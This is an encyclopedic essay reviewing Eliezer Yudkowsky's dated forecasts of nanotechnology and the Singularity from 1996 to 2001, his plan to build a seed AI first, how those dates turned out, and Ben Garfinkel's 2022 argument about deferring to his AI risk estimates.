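# Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts of nanotechnology and the Singularity, and their use in arguments about AI risk

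## The forecasts of 1996 to 1999

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and AI researcher who argues that AI more capable than humans will probably kill everyone. In 1996, when he was 17, he published a prediction that machines would overtake human intelligence within about thirty years. By 1999 he was also predicting that nanotechnology would probably arrive sooner and destroy humanity unless somebody built a superhuman AI first. People still argue about these forecasts, partly because he put dates on most of them. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, cited them as a reason to give Yudkowsky's present view of AI little extra weight.

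Yudkowsky's early readers were subscribers to the Extropians list, an email discussion group for people who hoped technology would carry them past the limits of human life and intelligence. Much of the discussion took for granted the idea of a "Singularity", which the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge had made popular. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that humans would soon create entities more intelligent than themselves, and that the change would rival the rise of human life on Earth. He expected such minds to make progress much faster, and thought they might well create even more intelligent minds in even less time. He said he would be surprised if the change came before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same dates. Yudkowsky used the word for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence itself,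 after which, he thought, humans could no longer predict anything useful.

The idea of molecular nanotechnology came from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that programmable molecular machines could build products atom by atom. Living cells already do something similar when they make proteins from instructions in DNA, and Drexler's first chapter opens with a quotation describing protein engineering as the first major step toward a general ability to engineer molecules. People who could design proteins might make crude molecular tools, then use those to make better ones.

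A machine that can build almost anything can also build a copy of itself. This raises the fear of "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume the living world, by accident or as a weapon. One Extropian, Spike Jones, reduced the most dangerous version to a three-line program (eat, make copies of yourself, repeat). A subscriber posting as mark@unicorn.com (1999), in *Re: Major Technologies*, replied that goo this simple would soon eat its own copies, so it would need some way of recognising them. That is a fair objection to an accident with a very simple machine, but it is weaker against a carefully designed weapon. Yudkowsky came to worry mostly about weapons.

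### The arithmetic of November 1996

Nanotechnology plays little part in Yudkowsky's first dated forecast, although he wrote it to a man whom *Fortune* magazine had just interviewed on the subject. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, an email of 28 November, Yudkowsky (1996) told the man that he had missed the more important technology and set out a "Quick Intro To The Singularity" in six numbered lines.

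The calculation assumes that computers double in power every eighteen months, that matching the human brain takes about 10^17 operations per second, and that the computers of 1996 performed 10^12. Closing this 100,000-fold gap takes 16.6 doublings (2^16.6 is about 10^5), or just under 25 years. Counting from the end of 1996, computers would match the brain in late 2021.

The remaining three years come from feedback. Yudkowsky treated the eighteen months as eighteen months of work by researchers. Suppose the researchers are now programs running on the very computers they improve. When the hardware doubles in speed, they think twice as fast, and eighteen months of their work takes only nine months on the calendar. The next doubling takes four and a half months, and so on:

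18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years, at the end of which computing power "goes to infinity". Three years after late 2021 is late 2024, and Yudkowsky wrote "approximately 2025".

The arithmetic is correct, and a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by only five years. The doubling time matters more. If it is two years instead of eighteen months, the same figures give 2034.

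The six lines leave out the problem of knowing how to write the program, so a computer as fast as a brain automatically counts as one that can do research. The argument also depends on research speeding up in exact proportion to computing. A designer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a factory to make the chip and for an experiment to finish. If even a small part of each doubling takes a fixed amount of calendar time, the series no longer adds up to three years or to any other finite total.

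In the same email, Yudkowsky called his arguments "actually totally implausible". He explained that they were too optimistic because bacteria in a dish do not keep doubling until they outweigh the world, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think. Yet a few lines earlier he had told his correspondent, without qualification, that human history would end in less than thirty years. It is hard to infer his credence (the probability he assigned to the forecast) from these two statements. My best reading of the tone is that he was confident in the conclusion but had very little confidence in the derivation.

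He soon tried other methods. In October 1997 a fellow subscriber, Dan Clemmensen, was surprised to find him in the "any day now" camp, and Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, answered that the most probable year was 2008. He reached that date by extrapolating the trend in forecasts. By his figures, the expected date of the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020 between 1980 and 1995, one year earlier for every year that passed. The Singularity was therefore 25 years off in 1995, and since that gap was shrinking by two years annually, it would close in about twelve and a half years. He called this his "oddest calculating method yet" but found it "strangely compelling". In the same post he said that the Singularity would occur by 2025, and offered two-to-one odds that either it or the death of the world would come within two years of big money starting to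 flow into the effort.

The assumption that hardware is enough did not last long either. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) asked how much computing power a "seed AI" would need, meaning a program built to improve its own design until it surpasses humans. He thought it might need a hundred times the power of the brain if human programmers were clumsier than the biological process that wires neurons together, or a tenth if they were better at it. The 1996 formula gives dates fifteen years apart for those two estimates. Much later, Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) made a general objection that applies in full to his own email: the arrival of human-level AI depends on three factors, and only the supply of computing power can be extrapolated from a graph.

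### "Staring into the Singularity" and its versions

The email pointed to a longer essay on his website. Yudkowsky had announced the essay to the list ten days earlier in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), along with its "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He kept revising the essay for years, which matters for working out how old he was when he made a given forecast.

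In a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, Laurel Papworth (2005) copied out the opening as it then stood. It makes the same argument as the email, but with a doubling time of two years instead of eighteen months. After machines reach human equivalence, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, which adds up to four years. The reader is then told to plug in current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate for the brain, "and the numbers match in: 2021".

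People usually take 2021 as the essay's date for the Singularity, but the wording could also mean that computers match the brain in that year. The email's figures also put that event in late 2021, and four more years of accelerating doublings would lead to 2025, so the two dates may belong to a single forecast. This is a guess. With a doubling time of two years and the email's other inputs, computers would not match the brain until 2030, and Yudkowsky may have redone the calculation with newer numbers.

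The two-year doubling was in Yudkowsky's essay by the spring of 2001. An online index quotes it from *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, which it dates to 27 May of that year. It is doubtful that he used this figure in 1996, because he wrote eighteen months in an email recommending the essay. The nanotechnology passage mentions an experiment of 1999 as recent news, so he wrote or updated it when he was at least 19, whereas he first put the essay online at 17.

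In that passage, which Garfinkel quotes at length, Yudkowsky argued that the tools for nanotechnology already existed. Laboratories could make any DNA sequence and turn it into the corresponding protein. They could also position single atoms with atomic force probes, which have an extremely fine tip, and had recently used one to form a bond between atoms. He wrote that if a time machine existed, 100K of information from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that would deliver nanotechnology overnight.

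To estimate when nanotechnology would arrive, Yudkowsky started from a graph he remembered from a web page that had since vanished. It plotted the size of the smallest thing that people could manipulate, and the line reached the scale of an atom in about 2035. But the graph predated the scanning tunnelling microscope and IBM researchers' use of one to spell out the company's name in xenon atoms. He believed that Drexler was by then predicting 2013, and wrote, "My own guess would be no later than 2010."

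This is thin evidence for a date. Everything on the list is a tool, and nobody had the design. If the missing piece is 100K of information, as in the time machine example, the forecast depends on how long people will take to find it, and Yudkowsky gave no estimate of that. He moved the graph's date of 2035 a quarter of a century earlier because of encouraging news. One item was irrelevant to the question. He cited "artificial atoms" as a sign that nanotechnology was just around the corner, but these are tiny structures that confine electrons roughly as an atom does, and making them brings nobody much closer to building a machine that assembles molecules.

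He was more certain about what would follow the arrival of nanotechnology. He wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of a technology powerful enough to destroy the planet, and for that reason he wanted the Singularity to come first. He argued that civilisation would keep changing until it either created superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work) or wiped itself out, because only those two conditions are stable. He allowed that there might be several rounds of "nanowar" and recovery first, but his best guess was that the present round would end in one of the two. He gave 2010 as his latest date for the technology and gave no year for extinction. The common shorthand that he predicted the end of the world by 2010 confuses his date for the technology with a date for extinction.

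### Why nanotechnology would win the race

The essay contains little about how misuse would end humanity. Yudkowsky explained how on the Extropians list on 5 January 1999, when he was 19. Another subscriber, Bryan Moss, had proposed that people sketch the next few major technologies for fun, and had asked for no dates or predictions. Yudkowsky (1999) gave both in *Major Technologies*. He described nanotechnology as a wild card that "could stay unplayed or enter the game at any time", and thought the most probable end was grey goo or a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. He expected it all to be over, one way or the other, by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

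He expected well-meaning researchers to start the disaster by naively publishing what they had learned, which somebody else would then use. These researchers might work at Zyvex, a company trying to build Drexler's machines, or at the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded. Billy Brown objected that the people at Foresight had thought hard about grey goo and how to avoid it. A few hours after the first post, Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Major Technologies* that their main proposal, "active shields" of defensive nanomachines, was unrealistic. He thought the shields might stop machines that had malfunctioned but would always lose to machines that an army had designed to get through them.

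That left deterrence, the threat of retaliation that had kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. Yudkowsky thought it would fail because nanotechnology is more destructive than nuclear weapons, takes less visible preparation to develop, is better suited to a first strike, and offers greater gains to whoever uses it. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to nanotechnology might therefore attack before it was too late. He concluded that "the world will blow up" and called this "the logical consequence."

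Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear weapons is a real argument, and each of the differences would make a stand-off less stable. But he gave no argument for his claim about shields, and the rest depends on it, since a state with a working defence has less to fear from a rival's first strike. Brown objected that even a full nuclear exchange would only set industry back a couple of decades, and the Singularity would still come. Yudkowsky answered that nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet, so the survivors would face the same race on worse terms. Anders Sandberg pointed out that a second group would soon repeat any breakthrough, and then many others would too. In a further reply on 9 January 1999, Yudkowsky said he had never expected the discoverers to keep the technology for themselves. He expected them to publish it and someone else to try to monopolise it. This corrects Sandberg's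 account of his position, but it does not explain how anyone could hold a monopoly on something that many groups had learned to make.

Yudkowsky thought humanity's main hope was a "quick kill", in which an open-source effort on the scale of Linux, which he intended to oversee, would build a seed AI before nanotechnology arrived. Failing that, he recommended that nanotechnology researchers work in groups of three, submit to the best available lie detection and, though he thought this unlikely to happen, keep their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. He also expected nanotechnology to provide enormously powerful computers, and thought somebody should use them to attempt a Singularity at once. But he expected that attempt to come too late, because a seed AI designed for such machines would need months of debugging, during which someone would release the goo. In this scenario, software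 is the bottleneck and computing power is abundant, the reverse of his assumption in 1996.

Yudkowsky had also changed the order in which he expected events, moving nanotechnology from somewhere after the Singularity to well before it. In the 1996 email he had dismissed *The Diamond Age*, Neal Stephenson's novel about a society built on nanotechnology, because he thought merely human intelligence would be long gone before nanotechnology became so familiar. In October 1997 he thought nanotechnology might be a single breakthrough away and might exist for years before the Singularity. By January 1999 he expected it to come early enough to kill everyone. His central date for the end of the human era was 2025 in both 1996 and January 1999.

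Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, shared the fear. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Yudkowsky stood out for his dates and for concluding that the safest course was to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he kept revising until April 2001, he set 2010 as the target for finishing the AI and called 2005 preferable. He described 2010 as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not as the most likely date, and added that progress on both AI and those technologies might equally well be slower. He wrote that nobody could rely on having the AI ready by 2005 or on having until 2020 to build it.

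## The plan to build AI first, and how the dates turned out

*The Plan to Singularity* based its target of 2010 on Yudkowsky's estimates for AI and nanotechnology. In an appendix, he estimated when each major technology would arrive at the "current rate", assuming no Singularity in the meantime and no help from the other technologies on his list. He put AI at 2020 and nanotechnology at 2012, later changing the nanotechnology date to 2010 or earlier. Nanotechnology would therefore come first by about a decade, and he expected its weapons to destroy the world. To prevent this, someone had to build AI at least ten years sooner, which he thought was possible because AI was easy to invest in. Uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, would also have counted as a Singularity, but he put it at 2040, long after nanotechnology.

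Yudkowsky wrote that he was "not projecting" the future but describing how to change it, so missing his target is different from making a wrong prediction. But the two dates behind the target were predictions. For one of them, the arrival of nanotechnology, he gave a 95% chance of a date between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance of one between 2007 and 2015. He interpolated between experts' guesses, such as Drexler's prediction of 2015 in a 1995 *Wired* article, and adjusted for later progress. Reports of breakthroughs and large new investments then persuaded him to move the midpoint earlier.

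The date for AI had a weaker basis. When another subscriber to the Extropians list asked in September 1999 where 2020 came from, Yudkowsky answered that AI researchers would need that long to "think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not running things.

He had already described the race in similar terms in a March 1999 message, which gave 2020 as the realistic date for a seed AI and put "nanowar" before 2015. In the most optimistic case, his own project would succeed in 2006, but nanowar might come as early as 2003. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes more of the message, including his estimate that humanity had at most a 30% chance of "making it". The post restates this as a chance of at least 70% that nanotechnology would cause human extinction, which is a little too specific because his figure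 covered every way humanity might fail.

Another subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, told him that the discussion was as out of touch with reality as Scientology. Yudkowsky replied that there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed, and asked why not 10%, 70% or 95%. He added that no "mysterious protective field" would save people from their own mistakes. This is a good answer to someone who thinks extinction is impossible, but it gives no reason to choose 70% over 1%.

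The plan was to copy the growth of the Web. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture and a new programming language called Flare. Companies would use the early versions to help programmers write and debug software, and the money they saved would create an industry that kept improving the code. Eventually a seed AI would run on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky's main evidence that this could work was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced new ideas in fields from game-playing to chip design. He estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, with one developer working on Flare and himself on the AI. He admitted that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity.

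Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. People could design survival stations in space ahead of time, or a "brute-force" seed AI that would use the enormous computing power nanotechnology provided to make up for its lack of intelligence. In January 1999 he had expected a brute-force attempt to come too late, but he now called designing such an AI in advance the most effective way to prepare.

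### Was nanotechnology the reason for the institute?

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Garfinkel wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that, as he understood it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the justification for founding the institute.

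Yudkowsky's writing from the time mostly supports this. In the plan, which included a proposal for the institute, he wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." On 12 July 2000, fifteen days before the founding, he told the Extropians list that things would look much worse if nanotechnology came within five years and nobody had a brute-force AI ready. He also worried that governments might classify nanocomputers as military material and keep them from the institute.

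By then he no longer expected nanotechnology to transform the economy suddenly. He thought engineers might have to assemble complicated products painstakingly, and that materials would at first cost thousands or millions of dollars per gram, with prices falling tenfold every year or so. He still feared the technology, because he thought that even automated production of plain diamond would give a country better fighter jets, and that mass-produced nuclear weapons would soon follow.

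Robert Bradbury (2000), in *Re: No nanotech before AI*, questioned the same day whether there would be enough engineers. If diamond-building machines were to arrive by 2010, as another forecaster had predicted, the engineers to run them would be entering high school around 2000, and he doubted that thousands of teenagers were planning such a career. Yudkowsky's estimates included no comparable check on whether enough people would be available.

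The institute's formal statements were about AI. Its tax filings gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for benevolent. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute was analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity. He did not list nanotechnology, although the announcement appeared on the website of Drexler's Foresight Institute.

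I think nanotechnology explains Yudkowsky's hurry to reach the Singularity more than it explains the goal itself. He had wanted to get there as fast as possible since 1996, when he expected the Singularity to come before any familiar use of nanotechnology. In the message of March 1999 he wrote that, from an altruistic perspective, he did not care whether it came now or in ten thousand years. He was in a rush because a longer wait gave humanity more time to wipe itself out. Garfinkel's claim is therefore fair about Yudkowsky, but these documents are weaker evidence about his two co-founders.

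### How 2020 became 2008

The institute soon published its own best guess that its AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It added that this was "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". Garfinkel dates the guess to 2001 and leaves out this caveat. The satirical post cites an archived copy of the page from 17 October 2000, so the guess is at least that old.

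In January 2001 a subscriber, Jim Fehlinger, remarked that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had gone from 2035 to 2025 to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected time. His main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing" himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, and no longer imagined a seed AI as the work of the whole human race.

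He gave three further reasons. The first was that he had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire only about 200 times per second, so he thought the brain used vast numbers of them at once to do what a fast chip could do one step at a time. A cut of this size removes the need for ten to thirteen doublings of computing power, which would take fifteen to twenty years at eighteen months each. Subtracting those years from the 1996 forecast of 2025 gives a date between 2005 and 2010. Yudkowsky did not present this calculation, but the new estimate would have been enough to produce the new date.

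Nanotechnology had also moved much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science and commercial AI to a lesser extent. Finally, he had begun to ask how soon he needed to do things to get them done before the Singularity. A safe answer to that question is an early date, so 2008 was by then partly a planning date.

Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, asked where the funding, the staff and the development plans were. Yudkowsky answered the next day that he had only said he *thought* he knew how to do it. He said the institute still needed tax-exempt status, a design detailed enough for engineers to start on, money, and the engineers. Its probable date was seven years away. Even so, the institute had given up the idea of an open-source industry, because Yudkowsky believed a better understanding of seed AI might let a small private team do the job.

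By October 2001 Yudkowsky was treating 2008 as a forecast. He described his estimate as a curve that peaked between 2008 and 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020, assuming no nuclear war and no violent revolt against technology. The next day he said that 2005 to 2020 covered nine-tenths of the probability. He would extend this to 2025 if nobody organised a drive for the Singularity, "but that's it", and he called a forecast of 2050 absurd. Eugene Leitl had joked that predicting 2040 or 2050 was a good way to avoid looking foolish. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real temptation and wrote, "I expose myself to the test of fire. If I'm wrong, I'm wrong."

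### Who shared the fear, and who shared the dates

Bill Joy's fears came partly from his shock at hearing the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he respected, argue that sentient robots were a near-term possibility (Joy, 2000). But Joy himself did not expect computers to be powerful enough for such machines until about 2030. Contrary to Yudkowsky, he concluded that people should give up the most dangerous research.

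The philosopher Nick Bostrom's views were closer to Yudkowsky's. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) lists ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth. Bostrom's reasons resemble those Yudkowsky gave in 1999. A destructive machine seemed easier to build than a defence against it, and rivals would have strong incentives to strike first. He also thought getting superintelligence early would help, partly because it could shorten the dangerous period before defences were ready. He gave no dates for the ranked risks, and said he meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

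The closest match on dates is a 2005 article by Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Treder wrote that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years and that preparing for it might be a matter of life and death. He was responding to a prediction by Lenat, the creator of Eurisko, that a singularity would come in less than ten years, but he offered no opinion on when AI would arrive because that was not his field.

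Yudkowsky's worry was common among people who took nanotechnology seriously, and several of them had dates like his. Dan Clemmensen expected the Singularity in 2006, earlier than Yudkowsky did. But by Clemmensen's account, most "mainstream" projections in 2001 fell between 2020 and 2050. Yudkowsky's dates were early even for this unusual group, and he was more willing than most to call later dates absurd.

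### Scoring the dates

The table leaves out the target of 2010, which was never a forecast.

| Forecast | When he made it | How firmly | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity around 2025 | November 1996 | Certain of the conclusion, dismissive of the derivation | Did not happen |
| Singularity most likely in 2008, and by 2025 | October 1997 | An "oddest" method, but a firm outer limit | Neither date held |
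| End of the human era by 2025, with a range of 2005 to 2040 | January 1999 | A central date with a wide range | Central date missed, range still open |
| Nanowar before 2015, seed AI in 2020 | March 1999 | "Most realistic estimate" | Neither happened |
| Nanotechnology by 2010 | 1999 to 2001 | "My own guess" | Did not happen |
| Nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 | 2000 | 95% | Did not happen |
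| The institute's AI in 2008 or 2010, with a range of 2005 to 2020 | By October 2000 | "Only a guess", dependent on funding | The institute never built it |
| Singularity between 2005 and 2020, or by 2025 without an organised drive | October 2001 | About 90% | Did not happen |
| "2021", for either the Singularity or brain-equivalent computers | By 2005 | The output of a formula | Wrong for the Singularity, right for the hardware |

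The nanotechnology forecasts did worst. Yudkowsky had put a 95% probability on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, but as of December 2026 nobody has built a programmable machine that can assemble products atom by atom, let alone one that copies itself. The forecast assumed only ordinary progress, so an unmet condition doesn't explain its failure. Some of the tools that encouraged him have improved a great deal. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins on computers, and Drexler had seen protein design as a first step toward machines that build atom by atom.

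Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving is harder to judge. Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence against it, because outcomes with a 30% chance often happen. The fact that the weapons he feared never existed is stronger evidence.

The AI project never came close to testing its design. The institute announced the start of work on Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, when Yudkowsky was still looking for "extremely bright programmers", according to Timelines. He had warned that the date depended on funding, which is a partial defence of the institute's guess. That defence doesn't apply to his October 2001 forecast, which covered a Singularity brought about by anyone and allowed five extra years if there was no organised effort.

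The forecast of 2025 is harder to judge. The thirty years that Yudkowsky gave human history in his 1996 email ran out in November 2026. By then AI models could do much of a programmer's work and were improving fast, but none was a superintelligence, and humans still ran the world. Even so, about 2025 was a much better estimate for the arrival of superintelligence than 2008, and it may turn out to have been better than 2050.

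Yudkowsky's first forecast was therefore better than his later ones. The reasons he gave for moving the date to 2008 were all things he believed he had learned since 1996, including how to build the AI.

Yudkowsky deserves only limited credit for the closeness of 2025, because the key step in his derivation failed. The 1996 calculation required computers that could perform 10^17 operations per second by late 2021. By his own later figures, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a single large cluster of Google's AI chips could do about ten times that in 2021, so the hardware was ready on time. His series of ever-shorter doublings should then have reached its end by late 2024, but it didn't.

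### What Yudkowsky took back

Yudkowsky writes on his personal website that he considers "everything dated 2002 or earlier" to be "completely obsolete". This covers every forecast in the table from 1996 to 2001, but he does not explain there which parts were wrong. He says that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the regular doubling that the 1996 calculation depended on. He still expects machines to surpass humans "very shortly – on a historical scale", but no longer gives a year.

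In 2008 he described his early views in a series of blog posts, including *Raised in Technophilia*, *My Naturalistic Awakening* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. The awakening was his realisation, some time between 2000 and 2003, that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky's main criticism of his old plans is that they neglected alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are good for people. The error he admits in these posts is about what a superhuman AI would do, and has little to do with when it or nanotechnology would arrive.

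The two errors are connected, however, because his mistaken forecast of nanotechnology made it easier to neglect alignment. In the plan he wrote that nanotechnology left no room to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". Somebody who expects the world to end in about 2010 has a reason to accept a risky AI in 2008, but that reason disappears if the 2010 date is wrong by decades.

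Yudkowsky addressed the dates in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which is mostly an imaginary dialogue. In it, a version of Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run the institute, brings up "a certain teenaged futurist" who had made his own predictions about AI. Yudkowsky quotes his own forecast of March 1999 and accepts that the teenager was "plainly and simply wrong". He also concedes that predicting AI from the computing power of the brain "didn't work when a certain teenager tried it". But he is reluctant to use the episode as an argument, because he dislikes people who fail at something and then assume that nobody else could do better.

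Another character complains that the young man did not even give a probability distribution. Yudkowsky answers that almost nobody did so in 1999, and that it is unfair to hold a nineteen-year-old to later standards. That is a reasonable defence of the one message, but a poor description of his practice at the time. Within a year of that message he had published the 95% and 65% ranges for nanotechnology, which were too narrow, and in October 2001 he called himself "quantitative and probabilistic".

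Six months before Garfinkel's criticism, Yudkowsky clearly admitted in this passage that he had misjudged when AI would arrive. He says much less about nanotechnology. The sentence he quotes includes the prediction of nanowar, but he then discusses forecasting AI and does not explain why he had expected the weapons so soon.

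## Garfinkel's argument of 2022 and the replies about youth, retraction and selection

In April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong, a forum he had founded. He treated extinction by AI as virtually certain and told readers that the best they could hope for was to "die with dignity". The essay alarmed many people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, found no substantial argument in it and could not imagine the same text having nearly as large an effect under another name. He took the reaction as a sign of how many people defer to Yudkowsky, moving their own views toward his because of who he is.

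The reaction is weaker evidence of deference than Garfinkel thought. When someone who has worked on a problem for two decades says he expects to fail, even people who don't share his estimate will take notice. But Garfinkel had other evidence of deference. Some people openly gave Yudkowsky's reputation as a reason for their views, and Garfinkel had even come across the idea that Yudkowsky was virtually the only person who could think clearly about the subject. He feared that if Yudkowsky's estimate was much too high, people would neglect other dangers, suffer needless anxiety and make the movement look like a cult.

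A month earlier, on 20 May, Jotto999 (2022), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, had complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky implied he was good at forecasting AI without having a record that anyone could score. Jotto999 argued that a proper record needs forecasts published in advance, with probabilities and wording clear enough that people will agree on the outcome, and enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had mocked the users of Metaculus, a website that scores predictions, for being slow to bring forward their date for a weak form of general AI, but he had not entered a forecast of his own.

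The Metaculus users had changed their forecasts because of Gato, a single DeepMind model that could both chat and play video games. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also makes AI forecasts, agreed in the comments that Yudkowsky barely had a track record, but thought the mockery was fair because Gato only combined components that were already public. David Johnston, who had forecast on that question, said he had doubted that anybody would bother to put those abilities into one system, and when somebody did, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. His change of date is therefore little evidence of whether he had underestimated AI, and it illustrates why it is hard to give anyone credit for a forecast they never wrote down.

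The post did not discuss the forecasts of 1996 to 2001, and in the comments the AI researcher Paul Christiano set aside "the insane pre-2002 predictions". Yet these early forecasts come closer to Jotto999's standard than much of what Yudkowsky wrote later, because he published them in advance, dated them and sometimes gave probabilities. There are too few to measure his calibration (how well his stated probabilities match outcomes).

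### The argument and its six examples

On 19 June Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepted that there are obvious reasons to give Yudkowsky's estimate extra weight, since Yudkowsky has probably thought about the risk for longer than anyone else and developed many of the original arguments for it. But he argued that Yudkowsky's record cancels this advantage. In his view, Yudkowsky has repeatedly made dramatic, overconfident forecasts about technology, and the oldest have clearly failed. He added that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view, except that the technology predicted to kill everyone was different, and that Yudkowsky has not visibly learned from its failure. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI should count for no more than that of anyone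 else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject.

Garfinkel gave six examples:

1. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity.
2. In about 2001 he thought his small team had a substantial chance of building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what human minds can) before 2010.
3. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he was confident that a few programmers with new insights and little computing power could build an AI that would rewrite its own code and abruptly overtake the rest of the world.
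4. By the early 2010s he treated the arguments for extinction by AI as close to decisive, with a credence that he recalls as around 50%, although Garfinkel thinks they had important gaps.
5. In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about consistent choice to predict how advanced AI will behave, and which critics later said predict little or nothing.
6. He has never publicly taken account of this mixed record.

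Garfinkel calls the forecasts of nanotechnology and of AGI before 2010 "fairly clearcut". He describes the debate with Hanson, the early risk arguments and the coherence arguments as "somewhat disputable", because each counts as a mistake only if readers accept a particular criticism of it.

The debate with Hanson illustrates the difficulty. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had underrated computing power and data, and AI developers have since needed enormous amounts of both. Christiano discussed the same debate under Jotto999's post. He thought Hanson's timeline of about 300 years looked crazy, and that Yudkowsky had been unusually good on whether general methods would beat specialised ones. But he also thought that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 60 people when it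 released GPT-3. Ten months later another commenter counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

In 2008 Yudkowsky still expected nanotechnology, but by then he expected an AI to invent it. When Hanson asked whether he meant that the economy would grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, he answered that this sounded right only for the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology.

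Garfinkel advised people to read Yudkowsky's arguments and said that AI with the wrong goals might deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival. He put the risk this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called "extremely high". He noted that Yudkowsky does not ask anyone to defer to him. Because Garfinkel mostly set aside the arguments about AI itself, a reader could accept everything in the post and still conclude, from those arguments or from other experts, that extinction is likely.

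### Judging a man by what he wrote at 20

Habryka replied under Garfinkel's post that citing the nanotechnology forecast made about as much sense as bringing up someone's old high-school essay on communism. He listed some of his own beliefs from his school years, including that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Another commenter pointed out that many people are in their third year of university at 20, and that effective altruists take plenty of people that age seriously. Habryka explained that he had grown up with the German school system and was still at school at 19.

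Habryka also believed that Yudkowsky had originally written the nanotechnology passage at about 17, but the version Garfinkel quoted mentions a 1999 experiment, so that version must be from later. Yudkowsky was between about 20 and 22 when he published his overconfident probability ranges.

Garfinkel had raised the problem of age himself in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He wrote that it might be unfair to bring up such an old example, but that he knew many people in their early twenties and expected their current ways of thinking to be a guide to their later ones. He gave a better answer in reflections he added below the post. Many teenagers write silly essays, he argued, but hardly anyone that young decides on their own that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, founds an organisation to deal with it and spends years on the work. A belief that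 someone has thought about so hard and acted on for so long is better evidence of how they think than such an essay.

This is right about the effort, but it makes the belief sound less widely shared than it was, since Bostrom and Joy had the same fear. Nanotechnology was also not Yudkowsky's only reason for founding the institute.

The institute arguably counts in Yudkowsky's favour, since most people who say the world is in danger do nothing about it. Garfinkel agreed that the young Yudkowsky showed far more originality and initiative than is usual at that age. Those qualities are admirable, but they give little reason to trust his dates. Somebody who plans his life around a forecast has more reason than a schoolboy to check how he reached it, but Yudkowsky based his date for nanotechnology on little more than a half-remembered graph and some encouraging news.

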